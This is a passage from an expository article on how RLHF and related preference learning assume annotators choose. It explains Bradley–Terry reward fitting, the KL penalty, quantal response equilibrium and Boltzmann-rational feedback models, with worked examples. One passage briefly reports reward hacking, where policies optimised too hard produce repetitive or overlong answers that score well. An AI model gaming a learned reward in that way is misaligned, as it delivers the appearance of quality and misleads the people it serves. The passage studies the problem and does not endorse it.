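# Mismatched rationality assumptions in preference learning and policy optimization

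## How comparisons become a policy, and where rationality is assumed

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's choices. Developers show people two outputs, record which one each person picks, and use a statistical model to infer a numerical score from those choices. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions.

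Inferring a score from people's choices requires a rationality model, which is an assumed rule for how people choose. The rule might be that they always choose the better output, or that they choose it more often the better it is. Later training sets a second rule, for how the system should choose among its possible outputs. The two rules often differ, and researchers disagree about when the difference is harmful.

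### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to each possible answer y to a prompt x. This distribution, written π(y | x), is the model's policy. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and then to imitate answers that people have written. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe two limits of imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

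Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. In the example, a participant asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator (the person whose choices serve as training data) preferred that answer. The training algorithm receives only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, without any record of how much better the winner seemed or why.

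To get from such records to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r(x, A) is the reward, a single number for the quality of answer A to prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z increases and 0 as z decreases. An annotator who follows this rule is equally likely to pick either of two equally good answers and almost never picks an answer that is far worse.

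Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

maximize over r:  (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ))

The sum is over n comparisons. In comparison i, xᵢ is the prompt, wᵢ is the answer that won, and lᵢ is the answer that lost. Taking logarithms (natural throughout) turns a product of n probabilities into a sum, which is easier to maximize.

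Take one prompt and two answers, A and B, and suppose that annotators prefer A in 70% of comparisons. Write d for the reward gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The quantity to maximize is then 0.7 log σ(d) + 0.3 log σ(−d). Its slope is 0.7 − σ(d), so the maximum lies where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

If annotators split evenly between A and B, the gap in fitted reward would be 0. If 90% chose A, it would be about 2.2, and at 99% about 4.6. If every annotator chose A, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. In this small case, the fitted gap of 0.85 is the 70/30 split in other units. Only the rationality model justifies reading that number as a measure of how much better A *is*.

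Comparisons also do not determine the zero point of the reward scale. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the data as well as 10.85 and 10 because, as Liu and colleagues note, the likelihood depends only on differences between rewards. This does not matter when optimizing the policy, since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt cannot change which policy is best.

Real datasets contain few judgments of any one pair of answers, so developers train one reward model on all the comparisons instead of fitting a separate gap for each pair. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If that number were a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, fitting the model would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers. A neural network is more flexible, but it also generalizes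 from annotators' preferences in some comparisons to answers that no annotator has seen.

### From a reward to a policy

Once the reward model exists, developers freeze it and adjust the policy to score well. The usual objective has two parts, a reward to raise and a penalty to keep down:

maximize over π:  E_x [ E_y [ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

E_x is an average over prompts, and E_y an average over the answers that the policy π gives to a prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before preference training, usually the one trained on demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

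KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

For each answer, the ratio in the brackets is how many times likelier the new policy makes it than the old one did. The divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree, positive otherwise, and very large when the new policy keeps giving answers that the old one would hardly ever have given. The number τ, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. (Many papers call it β, a letter that also has another use in this field.)

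The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu and colleagues describe how a policy optimized too hard against that estimate tends to find answers that score well but that people judge poorly, often repetitive or overlong ones. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that staying near the reference policy also preserves the instruction-following that the model has already learned.

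The 70/30 example shows how much τ matters. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and the rewards are 0.85 for A and 0 for B.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective at τ = 1 | Objective at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time (the reference) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A 70% of the time | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Always A | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

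At τ = 1, no other mixture scores higher than the policy that gives A 70% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the policy that always gives A scores much higher than that one. The best policy has a closed form, which weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/τ), and at τ = 0.1 it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. The annotators and the reward model are the same in both columns. Only τ differs, and the developer chose it, often for reasons of training stability.

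*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces this two-step recipe to Christiano and colleagues (2017). It also discusses direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In theory, DPO arrives at the same optimal policy. It substitutes the closed form for the best policy into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it keeps both the assumption about annotators and the penalized objective in one formula.

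### Comparison-based rewards in current practice

Comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers reward the model for passing the check. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a checker usually measures only a narrow kind of quality and cannot assess tone or helpfulness. Where no check exists, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant kinds of supervision are preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading an answer). Researchers have also used rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and preference data to train models that write rubrics.

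NVIDIA's technical reports describe the mixture in some detail. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, sets out the training sequence for the Super model: imitation, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then the training of several specialist "teacher" models whose abilities are passed to a single student.

Two earlier NVIDIA reports include an RLHF stage in which the judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge receives a conversation and two candidate answers, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. It does this for every pair of answers that the model in training produces for a prompt. The judge's own training data include human preference collections. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies using such judges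 by citing several studies in which generative judges generalized better than traditional Bradley–Terry reward models. A system of this kind may never fit the textbook logistic formula, but it still learns from people's choices, and a judge trained to agree with those choices can learn their flaws.

Other laboratories publish less. The report on the Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026) describes a blend of fixed rules, reward models that score outcomes and generative reward models, with expert-written answers as anchors for style. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, but the phrase does not specify how their selections are used in training. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but not where the reward comes from.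 Human comparisons are still in use, but outsiders cannot work out how much of a leading model's behaviour they account for.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, instead of a person, picks the better of two answers, and developers can fit a reward model to its picks as before. Liu and colleagues write that, statistically, this replaces the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI system does. Developers still face the question of how the choices are made, but now for a language model.

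### Two rules with two jobs

In the first step, the logistic function describes how annotators choose between answers, and the description is true if they choose with roughly the probabilities it gives. The objective in the second step prescribes what the system should do given the rewards, so no observation of annotators could refute it. One can criticize it only for leading to bad results.

A difference between the rationality assumed in preference learning and in policy optimization is not by itself a mistake. A surveyor who measures a field ten times models the tape's errors so that they can be removed from the single length shown on the map. Similarly, if annotators who all want A pick B 30% of the time because they are tired or reading fast, a policy that always gives A serves them better than one that copies their mistakes. But if the 30% are people whom B suits better, a policy that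 always gives A ignores their real preference. We can't tell from the split alone which case holds, and whether a policy should reproduce the randomness in human choices is disputed.

A false description of how people choose is more serious here, because the second step optimizes the policy using the reward learned from it. Liu and colleagues describe the problem using a true utility u, which nobody observes, and a learned reward that stands in for it. The learned reward may be close to u on average over the answers that annotators compared, but optimization moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, some of which score highly because the reward model overrates them. A modest error in the description can therefore lead to a large error in what the system does. The error has no effect if it leaves the order of the answers unchanged and the policy simply takes the top one.

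The assumed choice rule can be wrong about how noisy people's choices are. The formula above fixes the annotator's precision, written β, at 1, but for an annotator who is twice as precise, a 70% preference for A means a true gap of only about 0.42, half the fitted one. Pooling different people also causes errors, since seventy people who always choose A and thirty who always choose B produce the same overall preference as a hundred who each choose A 70% of the time. Annotators may also be judging something other than what the developers suppose, such as how promising a behaviour looks, when the formula assumes they are judging what it has achieved so far. Some errors are systematic, so hiring more annotators will not average them out. If annotators regularly mistake the longer answer for the better one, the reward model will learn that length is good.

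## Quantal response theory

The logistic rule that turns comparisons into rewards is much older than preference learning. It belongs to quantal response theory, which deals with agents who choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. ("Quantal" means the agent picks among separate options rather than a point on a continuous scale.) The theory gives a rule for how a single agent responds to the values of its options, and it describes what happens when several such agents respond to one another.

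### From brightness to value

Psychologists built the first models of this kind to explain errors of perception. In a typical experiment, a subject judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) recounts that subjects rarely made mistakes when one signal was much stronger, but came close to guessing when the two were nearly equal. To explain this, Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the sensation a stimulus produces varies randomly from one occasion to the next, so the weaker of two similar stimuli sometimes feels stronger.

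In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simpler description, in which each option has a positive strength v and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength, so that P(A) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) for two options. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two drawbacks of using payoffs directly as strengths. Payoffs can be negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities. If two options are worth 1 and 2, the better one has a 67% chance of being chosen, but if they are worth 11 and 12, it has only a 52% chance. Setting the strength of an option worth u to exp(βu) solves both problems, because the exponential is always positive and a constant added to every u cancels out.

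The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that in the mid-1960s he noticed that people with different tastes will choose differently from the same options. An observer who cannot see their tastes can still describe how the probability of each choice depends on costs and other features. McFadden drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to turn this into a practical method, which economists later used to study questions such as how people commute.

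The psychologists treated the randomness as error within one person, while McFadden treated it as variation between people. Both used the same formula, so the 70/30 split in the previous section could reflect either. According to Goeree and colleagues, experimental game theorists mostly take no position on where the randomness comes from.

### The logit rule from random errors

Suppose option i has value uᵢ, but the agent perceives its value as uᵢ + εᵢ/β and picks the option with the highest perceived value. Here εᵢ is a random error and β is the precision. The errors shrink as β grows, and when β is small they can outweigh the differences in value. Economists call this a random utility model.

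Deriving a formula requires assumptions about the errors. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire assumes that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), each following an extreme-value distribution. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and the probability that an error falls below z is exp(−e^(−z)).

Suppose the error on option i happens to equal z. The agent picks i if, for every other option j, the error εⱼ is below z + β(uᵢ − uⱼ). Since the errors are independent, the probability that this holds for all the others is a product with one factor for each of them:

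exp(−e^(−z) · e^(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Multiplying by the density of z itself, which is e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)), and integrating over all values of z gives

P(i) = ∫ e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z) · S) dz,  where S = Σⱼ e^(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ))

The sum S runs over all the options, including i itself, which contributes 1. Substituting t = e^(−z) turns the integral into ∫ e^(−tS) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. Therefore

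P(i) = 1/S = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

This is the logit rule, and AI researchers call an agent who follows it Boltzmann-rational. With two options, the probability of choosing A reduces to σ(β(u_A − u_B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable precision β. At a precision of 2, the gap of 0.85 from the 70/30 example would give A about an 85% chance. At a precision of 0, the chance is 50% whatever the gap.

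If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is the probit rule, whose curve has nearly the same S shape but no such simple formula. Extreme-value errors are popular largely because they simplify the algebra, rather than because of evidence that human errors follow this distribution. The formula they produce also follows from quite different premises. The next section describes one such derivation, which assumes an agent who settles for an option that is good enough.

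### Luce's axiom and the duplicate bus

The ratio of two logit probabilities is P(A)/P(B) = exp(β(u_A − u_B)), which does not depend on what other options are available. Luce had taken this property as his axiom, and economists call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) treat Luce's rule and the logit model with several options as equivalent. They note that the classical justification rests on this axiom when data cover every possible set of options, and on a "product rule" when all choices are between pairs.

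The product rule can be tested against annotators' choices. If they prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds of each preference are 7 to 3. The odds of A over C must then be 49 to 9, or about 84%. Annotators who chose A over C 95% of the time would still rank the three answers in a consistent order, but they would violate the Bradley–Terry model.

Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960, and the best-known counterexample concerns buses. The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attribute this version to McFadden. A commuter finds the car and the bus equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the rest blue, but the commuter does not care about colour. We would expect the car to keep its half and each colour of bus to get a quarter. Under the logit rule, however, the odds between the car and a bus of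 either colour must stay at one to one, so each of the three options gets a third.

The problem comes from assuming that errors are independent. Whatever leads the commuter to overrate the red bus on a given morning, such as rain or a forgotten timetable, also applies to the blue one. Economists often deal with this by grouping similar options into a "nest" whose errors are correlated. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives the car's share as 1/(1 + 2ˢ), where s is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the errors of the two buses become more alike. At s = 1, the car's share is the implausible third. As s approaches 0, the car's share returns to a half and, as the slides *Nested logit models* show, each bus gets a quarter. The right value of s depends on the options and has to be estimated from data.

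This problem appears when someone applies a rule fitted on pairs to a larger set of options. A single comparison between two answers cannot show it, because there is no third option. A language model can word one answer in thousands of ways, and the logit rule treats each wording as a separate option, so an answer with many paraphrases gains probability at the expense of one with few.

### Players who expect noise

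The commuter's options had fixed values, but in a game the value of an action depends on what the other players do. If they choose noisily, a sensible player should allow for that. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) handled this case in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* by combining the response rule with equilibrium.

Let p stand for the choice probabilities of all the players, u(p) for the expected payoffs of their actions when everyone plays according to p, and R for the response rule. A quantal response equilibrium is any p for which

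p = R(u(p))

In equilibrium, the choice probabilities p are a fixed point. Calculating each action's expected value under p and applying the response rule to those values gives p again. The players make mistakes in choosing, but their beliefs about how often the others will make each choice are correct. If R and u are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, though there may be several.

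At a precision of zero, every player chooses each available action with equal probability. As precision grows without limit, players come closer to always choosing their best action, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach only some of a game's Nash equilibria, and that in nearly all games the theory selects a single one.

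### A worked example: asymmetric matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose at the same time. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Quantal response equilibria*, a tutorial for the game theory software package Gambit, uses an asymmetric version from a 1995 experiment by the economist Jack Ochs.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | row player 1.1141, column player 0 | row player 0, column player 1.1141 |
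| Second row | row player 0, column player 1.1141 | row player 0.2785, column player 0 |

The payoffs are in US cents at 1982 prices. A match in the first row is worth four times as much to the row player as a match in the second. The probability that the row player chooses the first row is p, and the probability that the column player chooses the first column is q.

In Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent between their actions, or they would not mix them. The column player's two possible wins are equally large, so the column player is indifferent only if p = 0.5. The row player is indifferent only if 1.1141q = 0.2785(1 − q), which gives q = 0.2. Oddly, the size of the row player's large prize affects only the column player's behavior. If the prize shrank to 0.2785, the row player would still choose the first row half the time.

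A logit equilibrium has to satisfy two equations together:

p = σ(β[1.1141q − 0.2785(1 − q)])

q = σ(β[1.1141(1 − p) − 1.1141p])

At a precision of 2, the solution is p ≈ 0.6175 and q ≈ 0.372, which we can check by computing each player's response to the other. Against q = 0.372, the first row is worth 0.372 × 1.1141 ≈ 0.414 to the row player and the second is worth 0.628 × 0.2785 ≈ 0.175. Twice the difference is 0.479, and σ(0.479) ≈ 0.6175, which matches p. Against p = 0.6175, the first column is worth 0.3825 × 1.1141 ≈ 0.426 to the column player and the second is worth 0.6175 × 1.1141 ≈ 0.688. Twice that difference is −0.524, and σ(−0.524) ≈ 0.372, which matches q.

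Here the row player does favour the row with the large prize, which game theorists call the own-payoff effect. It arises because the column player avoids the first column imprecisely, choosing it 37% of the time instead of the 20% in Nash equilibrium. The first row is then worth more than twice as much as the second, so the row player chooses it more often. The effect does not depend on the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues proved that, in a closely related game, raising the prize always makes the row player choose that row more often under any response rule that meets a few mild conditions.

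Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, refitted the logit equilibrium to Ochs's data and reproduced the precisions that McKelvey and Palfrey had reported.

| Periods | First row, observed | First column, observed | Fitted precision | First row, fitted | First column, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
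| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

For 48 periods the row players favoured the first row, as the own-payoff effect implies, although in the first 16 their preference for it was much weaker than the fitted equilibrium predicts. In the last four periods they chose it less than half the time, which no logit equilibrium of this game allows. The Nash limit was the best fit for those four periods, but it did not fit the data well.

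### What a lone annotator needs

The quality of two finished answers does not depend on which one other annotators pick, so an annotator comparing them is not playing a game and does not need beliefs about their choices. The equation p = R(u(p)) therefore becomes p = R(u), which can be calculated directly, without searching for a fixed point. Reward model fitting uses the theory's response rule but not its equilibrium condition.

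Quantal response equilibrium matters when the value of one agent's options depends on another agent's choices. This happens when two policies train against each other, or when an annotator takes into account that the system will learn from each pick. A later section describes forms of regularized self-play that converge to this equilibrium.

Noise can have far larger effects when people respond to each other's mistakes than when one person chooses alone. In an experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, two sellers each set a price between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sold one unit, and the higher-priced seller had to match the lower price and sold 0.8 of a unit. Each seller gains by undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is the minimum price of 60, yet the average price was 121. The average in the logit equilibrium was 128, using a precision estimated from an earlier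 experiment on a different game. If one seller sometimes sets a high price by mistake, the other does better by raising its own price a little, so the first loses less money by setting a high price.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Because quantal response equilibrium fitted so many experiments, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how impressive a good fit was. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, they proved that without the assumption of i.i.d. errors, the theory can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. The result holds for mean-zero errors that are either independent but differently distributed, or identically distributed but correlated. It also applies to one person choosing alone.

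The trick is easiest to see in a two-option example from Goeree and colleagues. Option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 2, and only option 1 has an error. The error is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. Under this random utility model, the agent picks the worse option 90% of the time, because option 1 then seems to be worth 3. Replacing 0.9 with another number would produce any other frequency. Correlated errors can produce the same result even if both errors have the same distribution. Suppose the error on option 2 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, and the error on option 1 is that number plus 2, wrapping round to the bottom of the range when it passes 20. The agent again picks the worse option 90% of the time.

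Goeree and his co-authors had replied to an earlier draft of this argument. They accepted the mathematics but argued that such errors are nonsensical, and that the remedy is to restrict the response rule. They called a rule "regular" if it meets four conditions:

- Every option has some chance of being the agent's choice.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an option's payoff raises its probability.
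- A better option is always more likely than a worse one.

Errors satisfy these conditions if they have an unbounded range and are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options does not change their joint distribution. Interchangeability is a weaker requirement than i.i.d.

Regular rules exclude a lot. In a matching pennies game where the row player wins 9 in one cell and otherwise wins or loses 1, Goeree and colleagues calculated that only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities are consistent with any regular equilibrium. In their 2018 primer, they add that practically all applications assume i.i.d. errors anyway, as do the standard models of individual choice. But Haile and colleagues note that in a 2003 matching pennies experiment, the same three economists rejected equilibrium with i.i.d. errors and could fit the data only by adding risk aversion.

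Both sides therefore agree that the theory's content comes from its assumptions about the errors. They differ on how safe the usual assumption is, and here the reply is weaker than it first seems, because Goeree and colleagues themselves show that fairly ordinary errors can break the fourth condition. Take three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal errors whose variance is 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others. The middle option almost never wins, because the third nearly always looks better, but the worst option sometimes gets an error large enough to beat both. (The paper puts the worst option's share at about half, but with a variance of 10 it is about 26%.) With only two options, unequal normal errors cannot reverse the order in this way, but they do make the precision differ from one pair to the next.

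The objection is also stronger in preference learning than in the laboratory, because experimenters set the payoffs and can check whether people respond to them, while developers have to infer the values from the choices. Haile and colleagues point out that when payoffs are unknown, choice frequencies from a single set of options contain no information about them without the full i.i.d. assumption. In the 70/30 example, B could be the better answer if the errors had a different form.

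They recommend solving this by observing choices from several related sets of options and assuming that the errors behave the same way in all of them. This gives testable predictions even without the logit formula. For example, when a person chooses alone, removing an option must never make them less likely to choose any of the others. If adding a third answer made annotators more likely to pick one of the first two, no random utility model with a fixed error distribution could describe their choices.

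### Does one precision fit?

A single precision for every game and player would make the theory much more useful. Under the logit rule, doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling the precision, so people should choose higher-payoff actions more reliably when the stakes rise. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this prediction by varying payoffs in asymmetric two-by-two games and found little support for it. According to Haile and colleagues, a logit equilibrium with one precision for both players also failed to fit the data. McKelvey and colleagues proposed giving each player a separate precision.

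Other experiments support their result on payoff size. Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised the stakes in an experiment from several dollars to several hundred, and Goeree and colleagues report that choices became no less variable. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or pass, which doubles the pot. At the last turn of one version, a player could take 320 cents or pass and receive 160, and a quarter of players passed. Goeree and colleagues fitted these data with a version of Luce's ratio rule, in which the strength of an option is its payoff raised to a power. Choices then depend on the ratio of the payoffs rather than their difference. For the last turn, the fitted rule gives a 69% chance of taking the 320 cents, compared with the 75% observed.

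Fitted precisions also differ between games. With payoffs again in 1982 cents, McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates were about 1.3 for one four-action game and about 0.25 for a five-action game, according to Turocy, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 for most of Ochs's experiment. Some of this variation may be sampling error. Turocy ran 100 simulations, each with 50 plays of Ochs's game by players whose true precision was 1.5. The estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, with the middle half between 1.05 and 1.88. Estimates also depend on the method used. For the last four periods of Ochs's data, the standard method gave a precision of infinity and an alternative method gave zero.

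Some evidence does support a fixed distribution of errors. A borrowed precision worked in the pricing experiment above, and Haile and colleagues note that one distribution accounted for behaviour across the different payoffs of a traveller's dilemma experiment. But they also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison across several games in which one predicted poorly.

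Giving each player a separate precision improves the fit, but the model then rules out fewer outcomes. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, a shared precision confines the logit equilibrium to a single curve, while two separate precisions can reach every point that a regular equilibrium allows. Reward models usually assume one fixed precision for all annotators and prompts. If people judge computer code more precisely than poetry, a fitted gap of 0.85 between two programs represents a smaller difference in quality than the same gap between two poems.

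## The Boltzmann-rational annotator

The logit rule was first used in reward learning to model people demonstrating a task. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from such behaviour. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the first work on it, from 2000, implicitly treated the demonstrator as flawless. Under that assumption, a single mistake by the demonstrator rules out the true reward function. Two methods from 2007 and 2008 instead assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so a mistake makes the true reward function less probable without ruling it out. Most later work built on one of these methods. Researchers also applied the logit rule to comparisons.

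### One rule for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a great deal of what people do around a robot fits this rule. Their formalism needs a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory (a complete course of behaviour by the robot). The translation is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories, not pushes or button presses. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

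P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Itself |
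| Correction by pushing a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | The robot's path for praise, the path the person expected for punishment |

The choice set determines how much a choice reveals. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug, and the reward depends on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the choice reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A person who demonstrates the same path also reveals that the goal matters, because they could have stopped somewhere else. Like the comparison,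 a push that moves the robot off the rug reveals nothing about the goal, because every path it could have produced ends there.

Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because the designer knows which options the annotator chose between. For a demonstration, the designer has to guess the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead the designer to infer the wrong reward.

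To combine several pieces of feedback, they multiply the probabilities, with a separate β for each piece if necessary. They tested this in small simulated grid worlds, where an algorithm could request up to ten demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at the start, and comparisons were more useful later for refining the estimate. Language-model developers also use imitation before preference training. But the simulated people made no mistakes, so the experiment measured how informative each kind of feedback can be and did not test the Boltzmann rule.

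### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for the exponential form. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose the best option is worth r_max and a person's choices are worth r_max − ε on average, so ε is their average loss. Of the many choice distributions with this average, Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(c) log P(c). This distribution is the most spread out, so choosing it adds the least further information about the person.

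Finding it is a standard constrained maximization, with a multiplier β for the condition on average reward and another, μ, for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Writing r(c) for r(ψ(c)) and setting the derivative for each P(c) to zero gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β · r(c) + μ = 0

P(c) is therefore proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where the precision β takes whatever value makes the average loss equal to ε. In the 70/30 example, a person who wants A but picks B 30% of the time loses 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25 on average, so β is 1. A loss of zero would make β infinite, and a loss of 0.42, the average from tossing a coin, would make it zero. Someone who loses more than that has a negative β and tends to choose the worse option.

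The derivation supports the rule less than it seems to. An observer who knows only the average loss can use maximum entropy to choose a distribution, but that is no evidence that people's mistakes follow it. The loss ε is also specific to one choice set. If a person's ε stays at 0.25 while the gap between the options grows tenfold, to 8.5, they will choose the worse option 3% of the time, and their precision will fall to about 0.41. If their precision stayed at 1 instead, they would choose it about once in 5,000 times. The derivation gives no reason to hold precision constant rather than ε, yet reward learning relies on a constant precision whenever it compares gaps between different questions.

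Cundy and Filan describe another derivation, by Ortega and Braun, which is closer to a theory of the mind. An agent starts indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. Its precision reflects how much energy it has.

### What the rule assumes about mistakes

Applied to an annotator with a single precision, the Boltzmann rule makes three claims:

- **Errors are independent.** Once we know the rewards, a mistake on one choice tells us nothing about the next choice.
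- **Costly errors are rare.** Each extra unit of reward between two options multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by exp(β), or about 2.7 at a precision of 1.
- **Precision does not depend on the question.** The same β applies whether the options are easy or hard to tell apart.

The last two claims are doubtful when a question is hard and the stakes are high. Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in the dose, and the dose in the worse answer is dangerous. If the true reward gap is 5, annotators with a precision of 1 should choose the dangerous answer less than 1% of the time. But annotators without medical training cannot check the dose, and might prefer the safe answer only 55% of the time. A model that assumes a precision of 1 would then fit a gap of 0.2, treating a dangerous error as trivial. We cannot tell from the choices on this pair whether the answers are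 nearly equal or just hard to judge.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If two answers differ only by a typo, 95% of annotators might choose the clean copy because the difference is easy to see. The fitted gap would be 2.9, so the typo would count almost fifteen times as much as the dangerous dose.

Near-duplicates also distort the choice set in demonstrations, as the painted buses did in the previous section. A person who likes both sides of an obstacle equally might walk round it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If the designer's map contains one path on the left and three almost identical paths on the right, the Boltzmann rule gives the right side a 75% chance. To explain the even split, the observer must infer that the left path is better than each path on the right by ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

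The independence claim fails for someone who makes the same mistake every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person walking to work who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and knows that the person only wants to arrive quickly will still predict route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as before. An observer who doesn't know what the person wants is misled further. If the Boltzmann rule gives a 10% chance of taking route A by mistake, the chance of doing so four days in a row is one in 10,000, so this observer will conclude that the person likes route A and will become more certain with each day the pattern continues.

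### Modelling habits

Laidlaw and Dragan deal with this by changing what the person is choosing. In the usual model, the person makes a fresh noisy choice each time. In theirs, the person makes one noisy choice of a policy covering every situation, and then keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π. As before, policies with higher J(π) are more probable, but past actions now help predict future ones because they help identify the policy. The model's prior also favours people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation.

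A simplified version of the commuter example shows the effect. Suppose the person has either a B habit, taking route B on 95% of days, or an A habit, taking route A on 95% of days, and we initially give the B habit a probability of 90%. The chance of route A on the first day is then 14%. After we see the person take route A once, the probability of the A habit rises to 68% and the chance of route A the next day to 66%. After four days of route A in a row, the chance of route A the next day is about 95%.

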